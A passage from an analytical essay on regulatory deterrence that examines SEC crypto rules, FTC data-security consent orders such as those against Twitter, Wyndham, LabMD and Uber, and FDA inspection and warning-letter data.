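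The SEC has since begun to write down its position. Its March 2026 interpretation sorted crypto assets into five categories and explained how a token can stop being subject to an investment contract, for example once the issuer has kept its promises. In August it proposed *Regulation Crypto Assets*, which would create two exemptions from registration:

- **Startups** could raise up to $5 million over four years if they published a description of the project and other basic information.
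- **Larger issuers** could raise up to $75 million a year, but would also have to provide financial statements and regular reports. Randall (2026), in *Atkins*, notes that those raising more than $20 million a year would need audited statements.

Laws against fraud and manipulation would still apply. A separate safe harbour would set conditions under which a token is no longer subject to an investment contract, so an issuer could know in advance when its duties end. The public had until October 20 to comment.

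Congress has not provided a firmer basis for these rules. The CLARITY Act would have set up a regulatory framework for digital assets, but it needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate and failed 49 to 50 on September 15, 2026. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

Two days later the SEC issued a five-year exemption for platforms that trade tokenised stocks (shares recorded on a blockchain). Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) explains that qualifying platforms don't have to register as exchanges while the SEC watches how the market develops. The exemption took effect at once, without the usual period for public comment beforehand. An exemption can therefore bypass public comment, which was one reason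 the SEC's critics had objected to enforcement.

In November Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two of its crypto measures, which they said could weaken investor protection (Ishtiaque, *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight*, 2026). On December 3 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that staff should move towards full rulemaking on tokenised securities in the coming months, but he gave no timetable (CoinLab, *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities*, 2026). Firms now have much more guidance than in 2022, but most of it consists of proposals, interpretations and temporary relief that a later commission could reverse.

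### Registration, disclosure and token prices

Registration is meant to give investors information. If the cases had worked as intended, many issuers would have registered and published it. Even registration might have left investors without the information they needed, though. In its 2026 proposal, the SEC concedes that the existing rules often fail to elicit the facts that matter most to token buyers.

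Gladius Network's case shows how little a firm could gain from coming forward. In 2018, Gladius reported its own unregistered $12.7 million offering to the SEC. The agency waived any penalty but required the company to register its tokens and offer buyers their money back. Gladius dissolved in 2019 without doing either. In the self-reporting model, the total cost of reporting matters, and for Gladius that included repaying money it had raised to build its product.

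Other firms closed a service or shut down. LBRY, which ran a video-sharing network, had published a good deal of information about its token, and the SEC never alleged that any of it was misleading. It lost its registration case and shut down in 2023, citing the dispute and its debts. Kraken ended its staking service for US customers under its settlement and restored it in early 2025. The trading platform eToro agreed in a 2024 settlement to stop trading nearly all crypto assets. *Regulation by Enforcement* cites work by the law professor Yuliya Guseva, who found that early cases aimed to clarify the law while later ones became scattershot, increased distrust and left the market with less information.

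Withdrawing a product can also protect customers. In 2021 Coinbase dropped a planned lending product after the SEC threatened to sue over it. The following year several crypto lenders, including Celsius and Voyager, froze their customers' accounts and went bankrupt. Coinbase might have run its product more carefully than those lenders did, but its customers avoided the risk altogether. This is the best example of a registration dispute that may have made people safer, though any gain came from stopping an activity rather than from the firm spending more on precautions.

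The evidence that firms moved abroad is thin. Liftik and Schulp both say that they did, but neither gives a count. In its 2026 proposal, the SEC says only that some issuers "may choose" to operate offshore. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because the European Union and other jurisdictions were adopting their own crypto rules at the same time, and those rules may have attracted firms even without SEC enforcement.

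*Uncertain Regulations, Definite Impacts*, by Saggu, Ante and Kopiec, is an event study of how token prices responded when the SEC named a token as a security. Over the week after an announcement, the named tokens returned about 12 percentage points less than the wider market's movement predicted, and the losses lasted for at least a month. Trading volume also rose before the announcements, which suggests that some traders knew what was coming.

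These losses show that investors took the SEC seriously, but not whether they expected legal costs, the removal of the token from exchanges or the discovery of a bad product. They also don't show whether the issuer became more careful. The losses fell on everyone who held the token, including the small investors the law is supposed to protect. A fine for failing to take a precaution would fall more directly on the firm that decided against it.

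Complaints are also a poor measure of safety. The SEC received 820 complaints from investors about crypto in fiscal year 2019 and 5,357 in 2023, according to the version of Grewal's speech on CLS Blue Sky Blog. Grewal presents the rise as evidence of growing harm, but many more people owned crypto by 2023 and prices had crashed in between, so the increase can't show whether enforcement was failing or whether harm would have been worse without it.

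### Customer assets at FTX

Grewal's most persuasive argument about safety is about custody, meaning who holds the customers' assets. In conventional securities markets, separate firms run the exchange, deal with customers and settle trades. The exchange doesn't hold the assets traded on it, so it can't lend or gamble with them. Many crypto platforms do all three jobs themselves.

FTX, then one of the largest crypto exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 after secretly using billions of dollars of customers' money. Its terms of service had promised that customers kept ownership of their assets. The SEC sued FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, for fraud a month later, when it could seek penalties for the misuse of the money but could no longer prevent it.

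Japan required crypto exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own after the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014. Mt. Gox had lost about 850,000 bitcoins, of which it later found 200,000. The law, in force from 2017, also required exchanges to register and have an outside accountant check the separation every year. In January 2018 thieves took about $530 million of tokens from another exchange, Coincheck, which had kept them in a wallet connected to the internet. Japan then tightened the rules, and since 2020 exchanges have had to place customers' cash in trust and keep at least 95 percent of customers' crypto offline. For the rest, an exchange must hold an equal amount of the same tokens from its own funds.

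These rules covered FTX's Japanese subsidiary. As FTX failed, Japan's financial regulator ordered the subsidiary to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. FTX Japan reopened withdrawals in February 2023, about three months after the collapse, and its customers could withdraw their full balances.

Most of FTX's other customers waited until 2025 or later to be repaid. The bankruptcy court valued their claims at the prices of November 2022, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. Customers with smaller claims received about 119 percent of that value in cash, or roughly $20,000 per bitcoin. By the first payments, in February 2025, a bitcoin cost more than $90,000, so a customer in Japan who had withdrawn a bitcoin and kept it was more than $70,000 better off than a customer who received cash for one.

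Both groups dealt with the same corporate group and suffered the same collapse, so comparing them makes it plausible that a specific, audited duty to separate assets can protect customers even when the parent company is dishonest. A promise in the terms of service did not protect them. LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange that FTX owned, adds some support. CFTC rules required it to keep customers' property separate, and it stayed solvent with that property intact.

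But these are only two subsidiaries. FTX had bought both as working businesses with their own staff and systems, which may have kept their assets out of reach regardless of the rules. Japan's regulator also stepped in quickly, so supervision may explain part of the outcome. The comparison also doesn't test Japanese rules against SEC enforcement, because FTX's main exchange was based offshore and officially closed to Americans, and most of its customers lived outside the SEC's reach.

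Separating assets also doesn't prevent theft. In 2024, thieves stole about $300 million of bitcoin from DMM Bitcoin, a registered Japanese exchange. Its corporate group covered the customers' losses, but the rules on separating assets did not guarantee that the group could afford to do so. The exchange later closed.

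## FTC data-security consent decrees: what the orders and later breaches show

The FTC's data-security cases are about precautions, such as whether a company encrypted its files or let staff choose weak passwords, whereas most of the SEC's crypto cases were about registration. The FTC cases are also useful for studying specific deterrence, because an FTC order can bind a company for 20 years and later breaches often become public.

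### From a breach to an order

In 2009 hackers twice gained administrative control of Twitter, which let them read private tweets, reset users' passwords and post as those users. Bailin (2014), in *What FTC Enforcement Actions Teach Us About the Features of Reasonable Privacy*, explains that this was easy because employees logged in through the same public page as customers and used personal email accounts for company business, and Twitter did not enforce a password policy.

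The FTC investigated Twitter and drew up a complaint. Such complaints can allege deception, meaning that a company broke its promises about security, or unfairness, which depends on the harm to consumers. Twitter had told users that it protected their information, so the FTC charged it with deception. A company can fight the charge before an administrative law judge, then the FTC's commissioners, and finally a federal appeals court. Twitter settled, and its order became final in March 2011. The order barred it from misleading users about security for 20 years and required a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years for ten years. Many other orders require assessments for the full 20 years.

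Twitter paid no fine because the FTC Act allows civil penalties for breaking a final order or knowingly breaking certain rules, but not for a first unfair or deceptive practice. When the FTC collects a fine in a first case, it usually relies on another statute, such as the one on children's data. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* also stopped the agency from using its main route to court to recover consumers' money. The Atlantic Council's *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* warns that firms may therefore have little incentive to invest in security before the FTC takes action against them.

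The order itself is costly, however. If an order added $1 million a year to a company's costs for 20 years, and a careless company had a 1 percent chance of receiving one, the expected cost would be $200,000, which would justify very little spending on security. A company already under an order has a much stronger incentive. In 2018 a court could impose penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing one, so a single failure that lasted a year could cost about $15 million.

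### What the complaints have in common

Companies have to infer what the FTC considers reasonable largely from its cases against others. Bailin examined 47 cases from 2002 to 2014 in which the FTC had faulted a privacy or security programme. Because the orders used terse, standard language, she used the complaints instead, inferring what each company should have done from what it had allegedly failed to do. Encryption came up in 27 of the cases.

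Fazlioglu (2018), in *What FTC Enforcement Actions Teach Us About the Makings of Reasonable Privacy*, updated this work with 50 cases from August 2014 to May 2018. Many had little to do with security. She names 22 companies that the FTC accused of falsely claiming to take part in international privacy programmes, and only ten that agreed to both a security programme and outside assessments. Counting all FTC privacy cases would therefore greatly overstate how often the FTC acts against companies with poor security.

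The Atlantic Council used a narrower definition. It selected 47 cases from 2002 to 2024 that involved hacking or a software flaw and rested only on the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In 44 of them, the complaint alleged that the company's security was not reasonable.

| Alleged failure | Number of complaints (out of 44) |
|---|---|
| Storing personal data unencrypted | 20 |
| Leaving well-known software flaws open | 17 |
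| Poor control or monitoring of network access | 14 |
| Not training staff | 12 |
| Not testing or auditing systems | 11 |
| Allowing weak passwords | 10 |
| Keeping data with no business need | 10 |
| Not overseeing outside service providers | 8 |
| Installing software updates late | 5 |
| Not using multi-factor authentication | 3 |

The FTC typically argues that a company should have known better by pointing to expert warnings, earlier attacks on others and cheap or free remedies. Nine complaints involved SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form. In an early case, against the clothing company Guess, the FTC noted that experts had warned about such attacks since 1997. The most recent of the nine dates from 2023, so two decades of cases had not eliminated even this basic mistake, but it's impossible to tell from the complaints how many other companies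 fixed it.

The FTC also uses its own cases as warnings. When it accused Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, of leaving login credentials on the code-sharing site GitHub, it noted that its 2018 complaint against Uber had described the same problem. Drizly evidently hadn't acted on that warning. The FTC has a few dozen staff in its privacy division and brings only about two such cases a year, so it depends on other companies to heed its complaints.

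Case-by-case enforcement has let the FTC change its security expectations quickly. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, it criticised companies for not making people change their passwords regularly, and in 2014 Bailin listed changes every 90 days as an example of good practice. In 2016 the FTC advised companies to reconsider the practice because research had found that it did little for security. Without amending a rule, the agency stopped citing the lack of regular password changes in complaints and, in 2022, began to cite missing multi-factor authentication.

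This flexibility leaves companies uncertain about what the FTC requires. The IAPP's *The Blind Men, the Elephant and the FTC's Data Security Standards* points out that a list of failures doesn't show how much security would be enough. If a complaint lists eight failures, a company that has fixed six of them can't tell whether the FTC could still act against it. By Calfee and Craswell's reasoning, such a company might invest too little or too much in security.

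### Wyndham and LabMD

According to Pfeifle's *What's Reasonable Security?*, about 40 companies had settled before the hotel company Wyndham became the first to go to court over what reasonable security means. This pattern is unsurprising under the settlement model, because a company that faces no fine has little to gain from an expensive trial unless it expects the order to be very burdensome or wants to limit the agency's power.

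Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment-card data belonging to more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham argued that it lacked fair notice because the FTC had never specified which security measures it required, but the Third Circuit appeals court rejected this argument in 2015. Because Wyndham itself maintained that no FTC ruling on cybersecurity deserved deference, the court held that the company was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant, not of the FTC's detailed interpretation.

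The statute's test is whether a practice causes substantial harm that its benefits don't outweigh. The court took this to mean weighing the likelihood and size of the harm at a given level of security against the cost of stronger security, which is close to the x + p(x)H of the economic models. Wyndham's case was not close, though the outcome of a close case might be hard to predict. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points, left some customer files unencrypted and let some users keep factory-set passwords. The court added that after the second attack Wyndham should have realised that its practices might fail the test.

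The judges agreed with Wyndham that it could have learned little from earlier consent orders about what the law required. The FTC's complaints and its 2007 security guide were more useful, because in them the agency had criticised many of the practices Wyndham was accused of. Wyndham settled later that year and accepted a security programme and outside assessments, again without a fine.

LabMD, a medical laboratory, got further by challenging the FTC's order. Someone had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, which exposed a file containing 9,300 patients' details. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC, which issued a complaint in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC had not proved that consumers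 were harmed or likely to be, but the commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD to create a "reasonably designed" security programme.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), the Eleventh Circuit struck down the FTC's data-security order against LabMD. The court assumed that LabMD's security had been unfair but held that the order was too vague to enforce. If the FTC accused LabMD of omitting a security measure, each side could call an equally qualified expert, the two could disagree about whether a reasonable programme required the measure, and nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them. If the judge required the measure anyway, the FTC could return to ask for more, until the court was in effect managing the company. Heavy penalties for breaking such a vague order might also violate due process.

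The two rulings are compatible. *Wyndham* allowed the FTC to judge past conduct by a general standard, while *LabMD* required precision in an order that governs a company's future conduct and carries daily penalties for violations. Together they let the agency begin with a vague ex post standard, as long as it ends with a reasonably specific ex ante rule for that company. The process can be slow. The *LabMD* ruling came ten years after Tiversa found the file, and by then the laboratory had gone out of business.

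### More specific orders

The IAPP traces the template for FTC security orders to a 2002 case against the drug maker Eli Lilly. For years the orders required each company to identify its risks and adopt appropriate safeguards, but specified few measures. After *LabMD* the FTC began to list measures that matched the alleged failures. The Atlantic Council examined 14 orders from 2019 to 2024. Twelve required penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break in, and eight required controls on who could see personal data. Seven required companies to log and monitor access to sensitive information, six required multi-factor authentication and three required code reviews. Nine set deadlines of 30 to 180 days for putting the security programme in place.

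The orders kept the general duty to find and control risks, so a company can't satisfy them just by completing a checklist. But Lawfare's *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC* notes that the 2019 orders dropped the word "reasonable" and argues that this put them at odds with the FTC's legal authority. The word caused the trouble in *LabMD*, but it also limited what a company had to do. Without it, a company might break its order by failing to control a risk that no reasonable precaution would have controlled.

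Some orders also bind executives personally. Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, must set up a security programme at any company he runs in the next ten years if it collects data on more than 25,000 people. Because this duty applies even if he leaves Drizly, it partly answers Galle's concern that managers may leave before a penalty is imposed.

The FTC has continued to bring security cases under the Trump administration. In May 2025 it finalised an order against GoDaddy, a web-hosting company that had suffered several breaches. In December it proposed one for Illuminate Education, which makes software for schools. The FTC alleged that the company had stored student data unencrypted and that a hacker had reached the data of about 10 million students by using the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The proposed order would require a security programme and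 the deletion of unneeded data. It included no fine, although California, Connecticut and New York had obtained $5.1 million from the company a month before.

That December the FTC also proposed an order for Illusory Systems, which ran Nomad, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Hackers had taken about $186 million in 2022 after the company released code that, according to the FTC, it had not tested properly. Unlike the SEC's registration cases, this one directly concerned how well a crypto company protected its customers' assets. In January 2026 the agency finalised an order against General Motors for selling drivers' location data without proper consent, a privacy case that again carried no federal fine.

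### Who assesses the assessors

Orders rely heavily on outside assessors, because the FTC is too small to inspect every company itself. Under the order the court struck down, LabMD would have hired its own assessor. It would have sent the first report to the FTC but kept later ones on file unless the agency asked for them. Critics such as the law professor Chris Hoofnagle say these assessments are less demanding than audits, because a company can help define the standard and the assessor can rely on what managers say.

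Facebook's experience supports the criticism. Its assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls had been working effectively over the two years beginning in February 2015. During that time Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on millions of its users.

In January 2020 the FTC announced changes to its data-security orders. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC announces improvements to FTC orders in data security cases* (2020), the agency would approve each assessor and reconsider that approval every two years, and assessors would have to hand over documents supporting their conclusions. Senior managers would also have to certify compliance every year, after presenting the security programme to the board.

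These changes make a careless assessment riskier for the assessor, but the company still chooses and pays the assessor. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more truthful after researchers changed both who assigned them and who paid them. The FTC has changed neither, though its veto gives it some influence over the choice. The assessor under Facebook's later order found several gaps in the company's privacy programme, which the FTC cited against Facebook in 2023. That is encouraging, but this was a different assessor working under much closer scrutiny, so the result can't be attributed to the new rules alone.

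### Twitter, Facebook and Uber after the FTC arrived

Three of the largest companies the FTC has pursued repeated their mistakes once they were under an order or investigation, so specific deterrence does not work perfectly.

| | Twitter | Facebook | Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's first action | Order, March 2011 | Order, August 2012 | Investigation of a May 2014 breach |
| Later privacy violation | Used phone numbers collected for security to target ads, 2013–2019 | Misled users about their control over their data | None in this comparison |
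| Later security failure | Hackers hijacked prominent accounts, July 2020 | Hackers broke into about 30 million accounts, September 2018 | Second breach, October–November 2016, hidden for a year |
| FTC penalty | $150 million, May 2022 | $5 billion, July 2019 | None; expanded order, October 2018 |

The two large penalties, against Twitter and Facebook, were for misusing or misrepresenting data, not for being hacked. They show that the FTC will enforce its orders but reveal less about whether the orders improved security. Twitter's penalty came nine years after the conduct began. Facebook's was about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, yet its share price rose when the amount was reported, probably because investors had expected worse.

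LifeLock, which sells identity-theft protection, is a better example of a security penalty. It agreed to a court order in 2010 and paid $100 million in 2015 to settle charges that it had broken the order, partly by failing to maintain a proper security programme.

An order can still change what happens inside a company. In late 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Elon Musk told staff to give outside journalists full access to its systems. According to a 2024 letter from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, security employees worried that this would break the order and had staff retrieve material for the journalists instead. Khan had an interest in showing that the order worked, but her account suggests that an order can give a company's security staff grounds to resist an instruction from its leadership.

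These companies are also unrepresentative because they are very large, attractive to hackers and closely followed by reporters. A small retailer that improved its security after an order and was never hacked again would not have made the news.

### How Uber hid its second breach

In November 2016 Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified to the FTC about the company's 2014 breach and what it had done since. Ten days later he learned that hackers had breached Uber again. They had used an access key that an Uber engineer had left on GitHub, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Revises Its Security Settlement with Uber* (2018). An exposed key had also caused the 2014 breach. The new breach affected 57 million people worldwide, according to Business Recorder. More than 20 million of them were in the United States, according to Davies's *Uber Data Breach Exposed Personal Information of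 20 Million Users* (2018).

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber kept negotiating with the FTC and settled in August 2017 without mentioning the breach. A new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed it that November. According to the JOLT Digest, Uber's chief information security officer conceded to a Senate committee the following February that the hackers had exploited the flaw, not merely reported it.

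The self-reporting model helps explain Uber's decision to hide the breach. An open investigation makes the regulator more likely to discover a violation, which should encourage a company to report it. But it can also make reporting more damaging to the company. A report in 2016 would have undercut Sullivan's recent testimony and revealed that Uber had made nearly the same mistake twice, while it was trying to close the investigation. Khosrowshahi had not been at Uber during the breach and had less to lose by disclosing it.

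According to the FTC, Uber had kept the breach from consumers and the agency for more than a year. After Uber disclosed it, the FTC withdrew the first settlement and negotiated a stricter one. Under the revised terms, the company could face civil penalties if it failed to report certain future incidents (FTC, 2018). It also had to send the agency all of its outside assessments, not just the first. The FTC still couldn't fine Uber for the original conduct, although the states collected $148 million in a separate settlement.

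In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. An executive in the same position who hides a breach now takes a personal risk that no corporate settlement can remove. The concealment probably harmed others too, because according to prosecutors the same hackers went on to steal data from the training company Lynda.com and demand a ransom for it.

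When a hacker got into Uber's systems again in September 2022, the company confirmed the incident publicly the same day. The hacker had already announced the attack to employees in the company's chat system, so Uber could hardly have kept it secret. The quick disclosure is therefore only weak evidence that the new order and Sullivan's trial, then under way, had made Uber more open.

### A rule that lists the controls

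The FTC's Safeguards Rule is an ex ante rule for financial companies other than banks, including mortgage brokers, car dealers that arrange loans and tax preparers. It took effect in 2003 and at first mainly required companies to assess their risks and adopt suitable protections, much like the early consent orders. The FTC rewrote it in 2021, and since June 2023 the rule has required encryption, multi-factor authentication, access controls and a named person in charge of security. Companies must also monitor their systems continuously, or run a penetration test every year and scan for vulnerabilities every six months. Companies with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these duties.

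In October 2023 the FTC added a duty to report breaches, which took effect in May 2024. A company must tell the agency within 30 days if someone obtains unencrypted data on 500 or more consumers without authorisation. A rule like this would have required Uber to report its breach, though Uber might still have failed to comply.

The list closely resembles the measures in recent consent orders, but it applies before anything goes wrong and to thousands of companies instead of one. It tells a dealer directly to encrypt customer files, so the dealer doesn't have to infer this from 44 complaints. But a measure can become outdated while it is still compulsory. If the FTC had written such a list in 2010, it might well have required regular password changes and then needed a new rulemaking to drop them.

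Under the Safeguards Rule, as under the FTC Act, the FTC can't impose a civil penalty for a first violation. The tax-software company TaxSlayer had no written security plan when criminals got into 8,882 of its accounts and used the information for tax fraud, as Fazlioglu recounts. It received an order but no fine. The credit bureau Equifax paid penalties after its 2017 breach exposed the data of about 147 million people, but they went to the states and another federal agency. The Safeguards Rule therefore gives firms much clearer duties than the FTC Act does, but adds little threat of penalties, so comparing the two would mostly measure the effect of clarity.

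### The missing before-and-after study

No published study seems to compare companies' breaches or security spending before and after an FTC order. Such a study would be difficult to do well. The FTC tends to act after an unusually bad breach, so a company's record would probably improve even without an order, while better monitoring could make it look worse by detecting more breaches. There are also only a few dozen orders, spread over more than 20 years of changing technology. A researcher could compare companies under order with others that the FTC investigated and let go, but the agency presumably drops the cases where security was better to begin with.

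The closest evidence comes from health care. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared health-care organisations that invested in security before suffering a breach with those that invested afterwards. Investing beforehand was associated with fewer later failures, but this advantage was smaller when an outside requirement had prompted the investment than when it was voluntary.

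One explanation is that organisations spend where their risks are greatest when the choice is theirs, but buy whatever satisfies the regulator when spending is mandated. Another is that well-managed organisations both invest early and suffer fewer breaches, in which case forcing the others to spend would not make them equally safe. Kwon and Johnson's comparison can't fully separate these explanations. Either way, spending under an FTC order is usually both late and compulsory, so each dollar may buy less security than one the company had chosen to spend before the breach. It could still be worth requiring if the company would otherwise have spent nothing.

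## FDA warning letters: what inspection and shortage data show

Unlike the FTC, which usually acts after a breach, the FDA inspects drug factories whether or not their products have hurt anyone. Its records therefore cover good plants as well as bad ones, although inspectors visit some plants much more often than others.

### From inspection to close-out letter

The FDA's manufacturing rules, known as current good manufacturing practice, cover everything from a plant's raw materials to its laboratories. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes three kinds of inspection: those before the FDA approves a new drug, routine surveillance once a drug is on sale, and those prompted by a specific concern such as a complaint. For routine inspections, the FDA ranks plants by risk.

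An inspector who sees possible violations leaves the managers a list of them, called a Form 483. No law requires a reply, but before deciding what to do next, the FDA considers any reply that arrives within 15 business days, according to training slides from the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance (2023). Firms have good reason to correct violations quickly, because under the FDA manual, staff should generally not send a warning letter if the firm has already done so. A promise to correct them usually doesn't prevent a letter.

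The FDA then classifies the inspection as "no action indicated", "voluntary action indicated" or "official action indicated". The last can lead to a public warning letter, which the firm usually has 15 working days to answer. Walsh, Kim and Petrikovsky (2025), in *You've Got Mail, and Twice the Time to Respond!*, found only two exceptions to this deadline among about 200 letters to medical device makers.

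If the FDA confirms that the firm has fixed the problems, it sends a close-out letter. If not, it can go to court to seize products or obtain an injunction, or it can place a foreign plant on an import alert, which lets officials stop the plant's products at the border. Under the manual, the agency can also skip the warning letter, for example when a violation is flagrant or could injure someone.

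The duties apply ex ante, while the sanctions come afterwards and grow more severe if the firm doesn't respond. One of the strongest sanctions is a delay in approving new drugs. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal year 2025 covers nearly 10,000 applications that required a factory assessment. By May 2026 the agency had turned down 28 percent of them in their existing form. Concerns about a factory held up 12 percent of all the applications, and in more than half of those cases the plant already had or provisionally faced the worst classification. A firm waiting to launch a profitable drug may lose more from such a delay than from a fine.

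Firms rarely go to court over a warning letter. In *Holistic Candlers v. FDA* (2012), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's position that they can't sue over one. A firm that wants to fight usually has to wait until the FDA seeks a seizure or an injunction. Even if a firm managed to sue, it would need the same agency to reinspect its plant. A fair notice defence is also weak when the rules are already public, and the letter itself gives further notice.

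The rules also generally require a company with an approved drug to report a significant quality problem within three working days, or within 45 days for a biological product. The FDA received 4,059 initial three-day reports in fiscal 2025, up 4 percent from the year before. As with other self-reports, the increase could mean that companies had more problems or that they reported them more honestly.

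The process takes much longer than the manual's deadlines suggest. FDLI's *Inside Warning Letters* (2025) calculates from those deadlines that a firm should expect a letter within 30 working days of an inspection. An annual FDA inspection report for fiscal 2024 gives a median of 183 days from Form 483 to warning letter, and 1,722 days, almost five years, from the letter to its close-out.

Those medians come from a few dozen cases at plants named in pending applications, and the pandemic probably delayed many reinspections. But the medians leave out cases that are still open, and the FDA says some firms never fix their problems adequately or choose not to try. A warning letter doesn't by itself stop a plant from selling drugs in the meantime.

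### Why more letters don't mean worse factories

The FDA's fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2019 was the last full year before the pandemic. GAO's figures up to 2023 include all drug inspections, but the FDA's figures for 2024 and 2025 leave out inspections for new approvals. The apparent drop in 2024 comes from this change in what was counted.

| Fiscal year | Drug inspections | Worst classification | Warning letters on manufacturing quality |
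|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,671 | 13% | Not available on the same basis |
| 2020 | 750 | | Not available on the same basis |
| 2021 | 365 | 30% | Not available on the same basis |
| 2022 | 763 | | Not available on the same basis |
| 2023 | 1,065 | Close to 2019 | 94 |
| 2024 | 972 (routine and for-cause only) | | 105 |
| 2025 | 1,248 (routine and for-cause only) | 18% | Not in the FDA's annual report |

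The letter counts come from the FDA's annual quality reports, as summarised in FDA Law Blog's *OPQ's State of Pharmaceutical Quality Report Is a Data Bonanza* (2024) and Claud and Schwartz's *Somewhere in Time* (2025). Claud and Schwartz report just over 1,300 routine and for-cause inspections in 2019, so by 2025 inspections had nearly returned to their 2019 level.

The share of inspections with the worst classification more than doubled between 2019 and 2021. The FDA had postponed most routine visits and was mainly inspecting plants it already had reason to worry about, so the increase doesn't show that factories had deteriorated. The number of worst classifications, calculated from the percentages, fell by about half, from roughly 220 to 110. The share dropped back when routine visits resumed.

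Letter counts also depend on where inspectors go. In 2019 the FDA finished inspecting plants around the world that it had never visited before, and a quarter failed to meet its standards. Citeline's *First-Ever OTC Inspections Drove Surge Of FDA Warning Letters In FY 2019* reports that these inspections helped cause that year's rise in letters. The failing plants had presumably been just as bad the year before, when the FDA had not yet inspected them.

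Unannounced inspections could have a similar effect. Foreign plants traditionally had weeks of notice, which gave them time to prepare. The FDA began testing unannounced inspections in India and China in 2022, and Pharma Manufacturing (2025) reports that it expanded their use in 2025. If inspectors find more violations as a result, the FDA will send more letters even if no plant has become worse.

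According to GAO, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its main inspection pool of about 230 positions between October 2021 and June 2024, and lost the same number. The FDA said vacancies and inexperience had limited the number of inspections it could complete. Fewer inspections lower a drug maker's expected penalty, even though the rules are unchanged.

Recalls fell from 912 products in 2022 to 674 in 2023 and 421 in 2024, while warning letters increased. The decline may not reflect deterrence, because one bad plant can account for a large part of a year's recalls. In 2023, eye products alone made up 17 percent of recalls, after contaminated eye drops caused an outbreak of infections in which some patients went blind or died.

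### What follows an inspection

Studies of FDA inspections face the same selection problem as the OSHA studies, because the FDA visits risky plants more often. Plants that receive warning letters may have more problems later than other plants even if the letters work, or they may improve on their own after a bad year.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied medical device makers, which the FDA inspects under separate quality rules. Their data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). Inspection results reliably predicted later recalls, so inspectors evidently noticed real differences between plants.

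Inspection results became less reliable when the same investigator returned to a plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third, whatever the inspection had found. Ball and colleagues recommend rotating investigators, which they estimate could prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total.

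Every plant in the study had been inspected, so comparing good results with bad ones avoids the selection bias that could come from comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones. The case for rotating investigators is weaker, because investigators may return most often to the plants that worry the FDA, and those plants would have more recalls whoever inspected them. The study also doesn't measure whether a bad result led a plant to spend more. A poor plant could invest heavily and still have more recalls than one that was good from the start.

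FDA data on repeat violations have the same weakness. In fiscal 2024, 58 plants failed to correct problems listed on a Form 483 well enough to avoid holding up a drug application. The data don't include the number of plants that succeeded, and they cover only plants involved in an application.

Testing drugs directly avoids relying on which plants inspectors chose to visit. In *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US*, FDA scientists found that some generics from US plants were no more consistent than those from India and elsewhere in Asia, and possibly slightly less so. The sample wasn't statistically representative, and the tests compared manufacturers rather than the same plant before and after a warning letter.

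Share prices are of little help in measuring the effect of a warning letter. *Oncology Drug Shortages in America* notes that manufacturers' shares dip only slightly when a drug runs short, but it does not estimate the effect of a letter. Many plants also belong to private companies or are a tiny part of a large company.

The effect of warning letters on other firms is similarly uncertain. The letters are public, and consultancies publish yearly analyses of them for the industry, so other manufacturers clearly pay attention. But no study seems to have measured how the letters change behaviour at other firms, as one did for OSHA's press releases and neighbouring workplaces.

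### When closing costs less than upgrading

In the market for generic injectable drugs, a strict quality rule can reduce supply instead of raising investment. Hospitals buy many of these drugs, including common cancer treatments, in bulk. Every approved version of a drug should work the same, and a hospital usually can't see which factory is better run, so it tends to choose the cheapest version. A manufacturer that spends more on reliable equipment therefore can't easily charge more for its drugs.

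Suppose a plant makes a million vials a year and earns $1 on each. An inspector finds that the filling line could contaminate the drug, and a new line would cost $12 million and last ten years. Ignoring interest, the company would spend $12 million to protect $10 million of profit, so it would do better to stop making the drug. The maker of a patented drug that earned $50 million a year would replace the line.

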